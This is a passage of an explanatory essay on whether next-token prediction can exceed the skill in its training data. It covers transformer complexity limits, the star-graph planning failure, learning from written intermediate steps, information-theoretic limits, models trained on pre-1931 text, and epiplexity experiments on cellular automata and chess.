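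*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers with realistic numerical precision can compute, in one step, only functions in the class TC⁰. These are the functions that can be computed by circuits of fixed depth, whose width grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, and in which each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses.

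Parity is in TC⁰, so a transformer can represent it, and the only difficulty is learning it. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is probably not in TC⁰, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a network with many layers may handle every length that people care about.

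A different design might not avoid the problem. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* points out that developers can train huge models only because much of the calculation runs in parallel, so any design that scales as well will probably have a similar limit. Models can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, but they can't do this during ordinary pretraining.

### The star graph

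Parity and ciphers are hard for everyone, but *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a failure on a problem that people would find easy. The problem uses a star-shaped graph, with several separate arms leading out from a central node. The input lists the graph's connections in random order, then names the centre and the end of one arm, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to that end. One simple method is to trace the arm from its end back to the centre and write the result in reverse.

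They trained transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 such graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did about as well as choosing an arm at random, finding the right path about one time in d, where d is the number of arms.

This happens because, in next-token training, the model's input already contains the correct earlier nodes of the path. To predict the third node, the model only has to look up the second node's next connection in the list. It can predict every node after the first this way, without knowing where the path should end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's movements. When they gave trained models a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

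Only the first node then requires a plan, and training on that node alone gives the model very little guidance about how to make one. To get the node right, the model has to carry out every step of the backward trace correctly. As with parity, a method with one wrong step does no better than guessing. If there are ten possible operations at each of five steps, the model must find one combination out of 100,000.

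With five arms, the trained model has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, on the first node and almost none afterwards. A model that planned would have no loss, so log loss rewards planning here, but the model doesn't learn to plan in training. This failure also differs from the build-up of small errors as a model writes. An error rate of 1% per token spoils about 87% of 200-token answers, but a program that checks the work and backtracks could repair many of those, while it can't supply a plan that the model never learned.

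When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, from the end to the centre, even models trained from scratch learned the task. They also hid the correct earlier nodes during training, so the model had to predict the entire path at once. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) still counts this partial success as evidence that revealing the earlier nodes causes the original failure.

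They conjecture that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may open with a conflict after already inventing the backstory that will resolve it. A model can learn to write the resolution from the backstory it has just read, without ever learning to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. Nobody has tested this directly.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap*, a 2025 sequel by Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, tests originality instead of correctness. One of its tasks resembles making up a pun, where the punchline comes last but has to link two earlier words. The model sees many examples of two items followed by something they have in common, and must produce new ones. Its score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other. Models trained to predict several tokens at once scored higher than next-token models and copied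 less of their training data. *Roll the dice* describes the next-token models' weakness as inefficient use of data, with mediocre results, rather than the complete failure seen on the star graph. In some of its tasks, no reordering of the tokens would make next-token prediction easy.

In a further experiment, however, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used one enormous star graph for all the training examples, so the network stored it in its parameters instead of reading it afresh each time. The network was trained on every connection separately, but on complete paths to only some of the ends. It then found the paths to the other ends, even on massive graphs and without guidance on intermediate steps.

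The same reasoning about combinations of steps would have predicted failure. The network succeeded because it had arranged its internal representations of the nodes like points on a map, with nodes close together if few connections separated them. It could then navigate the map without looking up each connection. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't fully know why training produces such maps. They suggest that this kind of memory could help models connect facts scattered across a large body of text, as Swanson did with fish oil, but they have shown it only on artificial graphs. Even so, counting the combinations a blind search would have to try doesn't reliably predict what gradient descent will miss.

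### Written steps

The strongest reply to these hardness results is that text often contains more than questions and answers. Suppose each parity example also includes a running total, giving the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on up to ten. The first entry equals one of the 50 bits, and a few examples are enough to identify which one. Each later entry combines the previous entry with one new bit. The learner has to test at most 50 candidates for the first bit, 49 for the second, and so on, or 455 in all, instead of about ten billion possible sets of ten bits.

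In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained transformers to compute the parity of half the bits in a string, with and without intermediate results. On 32-bit strings, a transformer trained without intermediate results learned nothing in more than two million steps, while one trained with them learned the task easily. They also proved that a simple recurrent network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if the training data shows enough of the intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from questions and answers alone.

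The model can be simple. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves a similar theorem for linear predictors, which choose each token by adding up weighted inputs. Such a predictor cannot compute the parity of even two bits in one step, but it can imitate any efficient program if it writes out intermediate tokens. For the parity of n bits, it needs only about log n intermediate tokens. Malach also trained a simple network to multiply two four-digit numbers without attention, the component that lets transformers relate distant words. After training on fully worked examples, the network got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4.

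These results are consistent with the star graph result. In both cases, training gives the model the correct earlier tokens, but the order of the steps differs. A worked solution puts the easy steps first, and they help the model reach the hard answer. In the star graph, the model must make the hard choice before it gets the tokens that would help with it. Bachmann and Nagarajan explain their result the same way. Writing the path backwards works because it puts the easy steps before the hard choice.

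More recent theory reduces the need for perfect worked examples. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies training data in which different examples add up the hidden bits in different orders, as different people might. For parities on 100 bits, the number of examples needed hardly depended on the number of hidden bits when every example used the same order. When the orders were mixed, it grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden bits, which is still manageable. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a small transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then learn to give the answer in one step as training gradually removes them. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model forms its own intermediate steps while it works through increasingly long parities, although someone still has to arrange the problems from easier to harder. Reinforcement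 learning is another way to reduce the need for such examples, and *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tests it on parity too.

Human text often leaves out intermediate steps. Published proofs rarely include the failed attempts that led to them, and the record of a chess game lists the moves without the players' calculations. Malach acknowledges that data with all the intermediate computations "might be costly, or even impossible" to obtain. Superhuman skills pose a further difficulty because no human can write a worked example of one. The individual steps might still be familiar, and a model could learn them from different writers and combine them into longer chains than any of those writers had written. None of the theorems guarantees that text written for other purposes contains the right steps.

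### The limits on people

People have finite compute too. Nobody can read a modern cipher without the key or pick out 50 hidden positions among 500 from noisy examples, so a model's failure to do so does not put it below human level. AlphaZero beats every human chess player without playing perfectly, so there can be a large gap between the best human performance and the point where a problem becomes intractable.

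This reply works against cryptographic hardness and noisy parity, but not against the star graph, where models fail at something people do easily. These results leave open how far above human level next-token prediction can go, which depends on whether a small improvement in a skill lowers the loss. Judging chess positions slightly better improves many predictions a little, so training can build on it, whereas finding nine of the ten bits that determine a parity improves none. Barak and colleagues leave open how far real tasks in language and programming contain searches like the one in parity.

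## Does a limit on information limit skill?

The data processing inequality limits a model's skill only on tasks where outperforming the writers requires information that their text lacks.

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Cole didn't need to observe anything new, because the number and the rules of multiplication determine its factors. By contrast, a reader in 1644 could not have worked out, even with unlimited thought, whether it had rained on a Pacific island on a day when nobody there kept a record.

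An answer is *implied* if it follows from what the model is given, as the factors do. It is *contingent* if the world could have turned out either way, like the rain. The best move in a chess position is implied by the position and the rules, a proof by the axioms, and a working program by its specification. (If several answers are equally good, we can take the first in alphabetical order.)

Let A be the answer, Q the question, T the training text and M the model. For someone who already has the question, the inequality becomes

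I(A; M | Q) ≤ I(A; T | Q) ≤ H(A | Q).

If Q includes everything that determines the answer, H(A | Q) is zero, and so are the other two quantities. A model that always answers correctly and one that guesses at random both satisfy the inequality, so it puts no limit on skill at such tasks, where only computation is scarce. For the rain on the island, H(A | Q) is positive but I(A; T | Q) is zero, so more computation doesn't help.

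Many real tasks require both reasoning and facts that reasoning can't supply. A programmer writing payroll software can work out how to sort the employees by name, but not what the company pays for overtime.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest example of skill at questions with implied answers. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and no human games. Silver and others reported in *Science* in 2018 that it overtook Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the trained program won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

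AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each legal move a, along with a prediction v of the game's result. During training, a search uses the network to look ahead through several hundred positions. The share of the search spent on each move gives a better set of probabilities, π(a). AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this way, and the rules determine the result z. Training then reduces

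(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the legal moves,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The second term is a log loss like a language model's, with the search's choices in place of a writer's next word. The network is therefore learning to copy a distribution, as in the imitation argument. But the search chooses better moves than the network would choose alone, so the distribution it copies improves as the network does.

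Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero seems to have learned almost no information by either Shannon's measure or the algorithmic one. But the rules of the game already implied every good move, and the training used computation to find them.

AlphaZero shows that skill can come from computation, but not that predicting text produces that skill. Ordinary pretraining has no search that improves on the writers' words and no rules that determine a winner. DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play. DeepMind also trained a separate network to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training.

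Some systems based on language models also check the models' output. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a DeepMind system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of them 56 years old. The system combined language models with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

### Facts that left no trace in the text

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, apply a similar limit to what a speaker meant. One of their examples, from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" at a building site. A dictionary explains the word, but a fellow worker knows from the situation that the builder wants someone to bring a slab. The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning has two parts:

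H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words).

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for someone who was there, and the second is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the sum of the two parts limits how often any reader of the words alone can recover the meaning, even after unlimited training. If a shout leaves five meanings equally likely, such a reader will be right at most one time in five.

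The theorem concerns a reader who sees a single utterance. Its definition of context includes the earlier conversation, which a language model often has in its input. A model that reads the whole conversation therefore lacks only the part of the context that nobody wrote down.

Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has also helped to train AI models, similarly distinguishes mathematics from physics. A valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but a physical theory may be consistent and still not describe our universe. Physicists already have several theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment has shown which of them, if any, is right. More computation could produce another theory, but not the measurements needed to find out which is right.

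In November 2026, for example, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, his model reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. One critic called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the calculations are correct, they only compare the model with existing theory, so it could still be wrong about nature.

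### Facts that the text implied but nobody had noticed

Sometimes the training text determines the answer to a question, or at least makes one answer much more likely, when the question alone doesn't. Then I(A; T | Q) can be large even if none of the writers knew the answer, and a model could learn the answer without violating the inequality.

Don Swanson's 1986 hypothesis that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's syndrome is the best-known example. Papers on Raynaud's mentioned thick blood, platelets that clumped easily, and blood vessels that narrowed too readily, and papers on fish oil reported that it reduces all three. Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". Anyone who read the two sets of papers together could see this one, but few people had a reason to. Someone who read ten papers a day for 40 years would finish about 146,000, while a library of a million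 papers contains about 500 billion pairs.

The papers gave researchers a reason to try fish oil, but didn't show that it would work. Researchers tested it in a trial with 32 patients and published the results in 1989. It helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. A perfect reader of the earlier papers could have given this result a sensible probability, but only a trial could show whether fish oil worked.

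Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues looked for such connections by computer in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (*Nature*, 2019). They trained a simple network on 3.3 million abstracts to predict which words appear near each other. The network represented each word as a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for words that appeared in similar surroundings. The researchers then ranked materials by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material that no abstract had called thermoelectric could still rank highly if it appeared near words such as "chalcogenide" or "band gap", as known thermoelectrics do.

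The researchers tested the method by retraining the network 18 times, each time using only abstracts published before a different year. Over the next five years, scientists studied the 50 top-ranked materials as thermoelectrics at about eight times the rate for random materials from the abstracts, and about three times the rate for materials with a suitable electronic structure. One of today's best thermoelectrics, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, ranked in the top five four years before anyone reported its thermoelectric properties.

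These figures measure what scientists chose to study, so the network may partly have predicted their interests rather than the materials' properties. But the researchers also calculated the electrical properties of the ten top-ranked materials, which were well above the average for known thermoelectrics.

In both cases people did part of the work, since Swanson combined the papers and Tshitoyan's team chose the word to compare materials with. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model could state such a fact itself. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between a known city and another identified only by a code number. Locating the unknown city usually takes distances from three known ones. No statement named the city, and the researchers didn't repeat the distances when they questioned the model. It could still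 often identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

The models could also identify whether a coin was biased after training on individual tosses, and write a function after training on examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially for complicated patterns. These results are direct evidence that prediction can lead a model to combine information from scattered documents into an explicit fact. But a person could also have identified Paris with a map and a pair of compasses, and the models had already learned where it was in pretraining.

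A recent example from the field of history is closer to ordinary research. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. IO+ reports that the drawings followed a common route from Montreal to Fort William, so many travellers could have made them. The model suggested the French aristocrat Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot and found his travel journal, which a 2014 dissertation had cited. Humphries confirmed the match by comparing the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey. The evidence had been available for years. However, the model had also been post-trained, so it is impossible to say how much of this success came from next-token prediction.

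### Models trained on text from before a cut-off date

A stricter test is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it for later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one such test in early 2026. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes a model that would learn everything people knew up to 1911 and then try to discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects a system to pass within ten years. Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1911 would not be a fair test, because this doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains.

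In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can come up with later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter (1935), Turing's theoretical computer (1936) and Chester Carlson's photocopying process (patented in 1942). They have not reported any results from such tests.

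They did test models of this kind on questions with implied answers. They showed the models a few programs in Python, a programming language created decades after 1930, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie received a function that shifts every letter forward five places and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improve slowly with size but remain far behind models trained on the web.

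This poor performance is hard to interpret. The old text was scanned, and conventional scanning software makes many errors. In the developers' experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from human transcriptions, or 70% after some automatic cleaning. A better model trained on cleaner text might do much more. A success would be hard to interpret too, because talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which means some later text got past the developers' filters.

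The developers also measured talkie's log loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several such models on 2,344 events, although the rise begins shortly before the models' cut-off dates. Loss should be higher on events that no one could have foreseen, but unfamiliar names such as Sputnik would also raise it.

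Other researchers have tried more recent cut-off dates. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI research agents on problems from 30 scientific papers and found that they did worse on those from papers published after their training data ended. The paper concludes that current models cannot yet extrapolate well enough to lead scientific research. The result suggests that memory helped with the older papers, but 30 papers is a small sample, and the newer problems may have differed in other ways. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes separate models trained on scientific text up to each year from 2013 to 2025. Researchers could use these models to repeat Tshitoyan's test with a newer kind of network.

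It isn't clear how much of general relativity could have been inferred from the text available in 1911. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but could not have found the assumptions. Newton's theory had only one known failure, a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its errors would also have attributed it to an unseen planet.

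But the discrepancy of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit was already in the text, and according to Science 2.0, general relativity gives that figure without any adjustment. A reader with enough time to compare many theories would therefore have had some reason to prefer general relativity. The theory also predicts that the sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which nobody measured until the eclipse of 1919.

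### A world that believed the Earth was flat

People often illustrate the ceiling argument with a society in which everyone believes that the Earth is flat, arguing that a model trained on its writing would reproduce that belief. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes a similar example from the writer Adam Mastroianni, in which an AI trained in ancient Greece says that nobody can land on the moon because the moon is a god. Felin and Holweg (2024) use Galileo as their example in *Theory Is All You Need*. According to *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, they argue that a model trained in 1633 would have rejected his view that the Earth moves, because most of its training text contradicted it.

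A perfect predictor of the flat-Earth society's writing would answer "flat" if asked what shape the Earth is. But the writers would also have recorded many things that depend on the Earth's real shape, such as the distances that ships sailed. Suppose ports A and C are at opposite points on the equator, B is on the equator halfway between them, and D is at the north pole (ignoring the ice). A and C are 20,000 km apart, and every other pair is 10,000 km apart. On a flat map, B and D would both have to be at the midpoint of the line from A to C, because each is 10,000 km from both A and C. But B and D are 10,000 km apart, so no flat map can fit all six distances.

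The effect is much smaller over short distances. On the real Earth, a circle with a radius of 1,000 km is about 0.4% shorter around than it would be on a flat surface, compared with 10% for a radius of 5,000 km. If measurements have random errors of 5%, detecting the smaller difference with reasonable confidence takes about 600 measurements, while one is enough for the larger. Averaging would not remove an error that all the captains shared. If the society's ships never went far, their logs might not contain enough information to settle the question.

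Eclipse records could settle the question of the Earth's shape with far fewer observations. A lunar eclipse happens at the same moment for everyone who can see it. Ptolemy reported that the eclipse of 331 BC came in the fifth hour of the night at Arbela, in modern Iraq, but in the second hour at Carthage. The sun must therefore have set about three hours later at Carthage (the true difference is about two and a quarter). If the Earth were flat and the sun far away, the sun would set everywhere at once. Aristotle had already noted that the Earth's shadow on the moon always has a curved edge. A flat disc would sometimes cast a thin shadow, such as when the moon was near the horizon.

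Someone could still defend the flat Earth by supposing that a small sun circles close above it and adding corrections for the ships' distances. In a two-part code, every correction makes the model longer, whereas a sphere needs only one number, its radius. An ideal reader of the records would conclude that the Earth is a sphere once the corrections take more bits than the description of a sphere.

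A real model might not get that far, because ships' logs and eclipse records would be a tiny part of its training text and would have little effect on its average loss. Its answer would also depend on the question. Naked Capitalism's *Could an AI Have Suggested that the Earth Is Not at the Centre of the Universe?* (2025) argues that a language model could in theory have proposed that the Earth goes round the sun, but only if it had the necessary information and someone asked the right question. By default it would agree with most of its sources. *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* similarly argues that if the text contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat, the model's answer will vary with the wording of the prompt. In the flat-Earth society, asking the model to predict the log of a voyage nobody had made would be a better test than asking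 about the Earth's shape.

Galileo's case is harder because the records were less decisive. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) notes that Copernicus's system was much simpler than Ptolemy's but at first predicted no better, and that only Kepler's refinements made it more accurate than every Earth-centred system. Even Kepler's ellipses don't show which body moves, because the planets would appear in the same positions if the sun circled the Earth and carried their orbits with it. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came in 1728, when James Bradley found a yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars.

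In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a model trained without heliocentric astronomy sometimes produced phrases about a moving Earth but never a coherent argument that the Earth moves. It produced more of these phrases before its additional training on Earth-centred astronomy than afterwards, so they were probably chance combinations of words rather than conclusions from astronomical evidence. The model had 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as talkie, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models. *Can a language model discover heliocentrism*, a forum post about a similar experiment, raises the question of whether such a phrase would be a hallucination or a discovery. One test would be whether the model also predicts the positions of the planets more accurately than the astronomers it learned from.

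## Do models learn more than the process that made the data contains?

With historical text, it is hard to separate what a model worked out from what the writers already knew. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data with a short program, because they then know everything the process behind the data contains. Finzi and colleagues ran several such experiments to test whether a network trained only to predict the data would learn procedures the program never uses.

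### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight binary digits are enough to write down a rule, and there are 256 possible rules.

The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with one to nine layers, and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of output for each of three rules:

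| Rule | New value of a cell | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Falls quickly, then stops | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

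Under rule 15, every step moves the row one place to the right and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the row has only shifted 48 places, and this shift is easy to learn. Under rule 30, a change to one cell soon affects many others in ways that look random, and the networks made no progress. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The networks got better at predicting these as they used more compute.

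The three programs are almost identical and take equally long to run, yet the networks learned very different amounts from their output. A program's length and running time are therefore poor predictors of how much a network can learn from its output.

However, these measurements describe what such networks can learn, not what the best program could do in the same time. If each cell is one token, 100 million tokens are about 1.6 million rows. An ordinary program could apply the rule 48 times to every row with about five billion cell updates, which would take a home computer seconds. Training even a million-parameter network on that many tokens takes about 600 trillion operations. The definition of epiplexity calls for a search over all programs, which would find the short, exact program for any of the three rules and leave almost no entropy or epiplexity. The measured values are high probably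 because the networks had to predict the final row without working through the rows in between.

### Hidden cells and hidden probabilities

In the next experiment, Finzi and colleagues gave the network a row of 32 random cells with the first h cells hidden, and trained it to predict the row that results from applying rule 30 four times. They tried values of h from 0 to 5. The program that makes the data has all 32 cells and only needs to apply the rule, whereas the network has to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it has already seen.

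Suppose five cells are hidden. There are 32 ways to fill them in, and over four steps they can affect up to 13 cells of the result. A network that treated those 13 cells as coin tosses would have a loss of 13 bits on them. It would do better to work out the result for all 32 possibilities and discard those that disagree with each new cell as it appears. Once only one is left, the rest of the row is certain, and the total loss is five bits.

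The networks' loss fell to h bits, and their measured epiplexity rose as they had to infer more cells. The compute they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they were testing every possibility. With 50 hidden cells there would be about 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a network could not learn to predict the result this way with any realistic amount of compute.

Finzi and colleagues also tried a case where inference is easy. Each example came from a random Markov chain with eight symbols. It included a table giving the probability of each next symbol after each current symbol, and a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using that table. They deleted the table's entries for what follows h of the eight symbols. The generating program only has to look up the current symbol in the full table and draw the next one. A predictor can also look up the symbols still in the table, but for the others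 it has to count what followed them earlier in the sequence. Each symbol appears 64 times on average, so the counts become fairly informative by the end.

The networks learned to use the table first and to count later. When some entries were missing, the networks' final loss matched the theoretical loss of a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was highest in these cases. It was lower when the table was complete and looking up was enough, and when the whole table was missing and counting was enough.

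This is the clearest of the experiments because the program that generated the data does not count earlier symbols. The networks learned to count them because they could not match the distribution otherwise. A network that can estimate unknown probabilities from a sample has a skill that the generating program lacks. The imitation argument is still right that a predictor cannot have a lower expected loss than the process it imitates, and an observer with the full table would predict better than the networks did. The extra structure may also be small, since a programmer could write the counting procedure in a few lines.

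Finzi and colleagues argue that this does not depend on predicting one token at a time, because every model trained on log loss has to output probabilities. They give the example of a variational autoencoder, which learns to generate data such as images from a short list of hidden numbers. During training it needs a second network to infer those numbers from the data, but it does not need that network to generate new examples.

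### When more compute removes the structure

A network may also learn something new because it lacks the compute to run the program that generated its data. For example, Conway's Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton with a simple rule that produces patterns that stay still, repeat, or, in the case of gliders, travel across the grid. Someone with enough time can predict a later state by applying the rule over and over. A faster method is to identify the patterns in the starting state, work out where each one is heading, and predict what will happen when they meet. This method needs a longer set of instructions than the rule, because it has to cover many patterns and collisions.

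Finzi and colleagues call a system emergent if its structure depends on the observer's compute in this way. If an observer with little computing time and one with much more predict only one step ahead, both can use the rule, and their epiplexities differ by at most a constant. If they predict many steps ahead, the difference grows without limit as the system gets larger. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

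They tested the idea with rule 54. One kind of model had to predict the final row directly. Another, which they call looped, wrote out intermediate rows first, so it could apply the rule in stages. With little compute, the direct model gave the shorter total description of the data, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Past a certain amount of compute, the looped model suddenly gave a much shorter total description, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped.

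Their explanation is that the direct model kept learning more patterns and collisions, whereas the looped model eventually learned the short, exact rule. They infer this from changes in the losses and description lengths, and they say only that the looped model "likely" learned the rule. The explanation fits the drop well, but finding representations of gliders inside the direct model would be stronger evidence.

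Limited compute can therefore force a model to learn more structure than the generating program contains. More compute can make that structure unnecessary, because a model that can simulate the automaton exactly doesn't need to learn the behavior of gliders. The drop in epiplexity does not mean that the model became less capable, since the total description of the data also became shorter.

Finzi and colleagues think such drops are uncommon, because the exact simulation is rarely feasible with the available compute. A weather forecaster who knows about fronts and storms is like the direct model. The physics of air molecules is much simpler to state than the behaviour of storms, but nobody can forecast by following every molecule.

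### Chess games in two orders

The order in which data appears can also determine what a model has to infer. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 from the starting row, and others to predict the starting row from the result. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to reverse, though nobody has proved it. The forward networks reached the lowest possible loss, but the reverse networks stayed above it at every row size tested.

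They then trained transformers on games people played on the chess website Lichess. Some models saw each game's moves followed by its final position, while others saw the final position first. Both versions of the data contain the same games, so they have the same Shannon entropy.

A model that has read all the moves of a chess game can follow them to work out the final position. If the final position comes first in the text, the model has to predict moves that will lead there, often many moves in advance. For example, if White's queen is missing from the final position, some move must capture it, and an early exchange of queens becomes more likely.

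The board-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning the games were harder to predict but the models learned more structure from them. The difference disappeared when the models had little compute. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these models learn only simple regularities, such as common openings, which are the same in both orders.

They then trained both kinds of model further on two other tasks. Both kinds did equally well at finding the best move in a chess puzzle, but the board-first models were significantly more accurate at estimating how far ahead one side was in a given position, measured in hundredths of a pawn.

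The models with the worse loss on the games learned more that was useful for evaluating positions. But some of their advantage may come from familiarity with the evaluation task, in which a model reads a written position and judges it. The board-first models had been trained to read a position before predicting anything else, whereas the moves-first models had mainly learned to write one. This would also help to explain why the advantage did not extend to the puzzles. The experiment compares two ways of training a network, and does not show that either network judges positions better than the people whose games it was trained on.

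### Text, images and video

Finzi and colleagues also compared natural data, where nobody knows the generating program. They measured web text, chess games and small photographs using networks of up to 160 million parameters, and found that text had the most epiplexity. They used published scaling laws to estimate results at a much larger scale, assuming a trillion tokens of each kind of data and 10²⁵ operations, roughly the compute used to train Meta's large language model Llama 3 70B.

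Language again had the highest epiplexity. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar. Representing patches of an image with entries from a learned codebook gave much higher epiplexity than representing individual pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the codebook method lets the model ignore fine detail and concentrate on what the image shows.

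They think this may explain why training on text helps with so many other tasks, including controlling robots and proving theorems, while training on images has helped less widely. The comparison fits this explanation, but text also differs from images in that people wrote it to communicate and it often states facts and reasoning explicitly. Comparing a few kinds of data cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the amount of structure.

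### Training on structure and testing on something else

If networks learn reusable procedures from artificial data, training on that data should help with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues report that Shiyang Zhang and others found this benefit in 2024. Zhang's group trained language models on different cellular automata and then on other tasks, and the models trained on complex rules of the same class as rule 54 benefited most. This agrees with Finzi and colleagues' later epiplexity measurements.

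In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five kinds of text, including scientific papers, program code and Wikipedia. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on average in seven tests of language and knowledge. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five models, chance alone would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in 20.

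They then used epiplexity to choose training data. Their method repeatedly predicts how much structure the model would gain from more of each kind of text, and samples more of the kinds with the highest predicted gain. They trained models on 15 billion tokens and tested them on ten tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary sampling | Best earlier method | Sampling by predicted epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
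| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

An earlier method from Jiang and colleagues uses a similar idea. The improvement over it is negligible for the smaller model and modest for the larger one.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues used one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write training text for a second copy. They rewarded the first copy when training on its latest text made the second copy better at predicting everything the first had written so far. Random characters or an endlessly repeated phrase would earn little reward.

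After further training on the seven tasks of a standard language benchmark, the second copy averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for an unmodified GPT-2. But text from a writer that received no reward raised the score to 76.0, so epiplexity accounts for at most a small part of the gain. About 2.2 points of the second copy's 2.8-point gain came from one grammar test, on which the unmodified model's scores varied widely between runs. The method gave no improvement when both copies started from random parameters. Su and colleagues call these results preliminary. Two of the five researchers also worked on the original epiplexity paper, so this is not an independent test.

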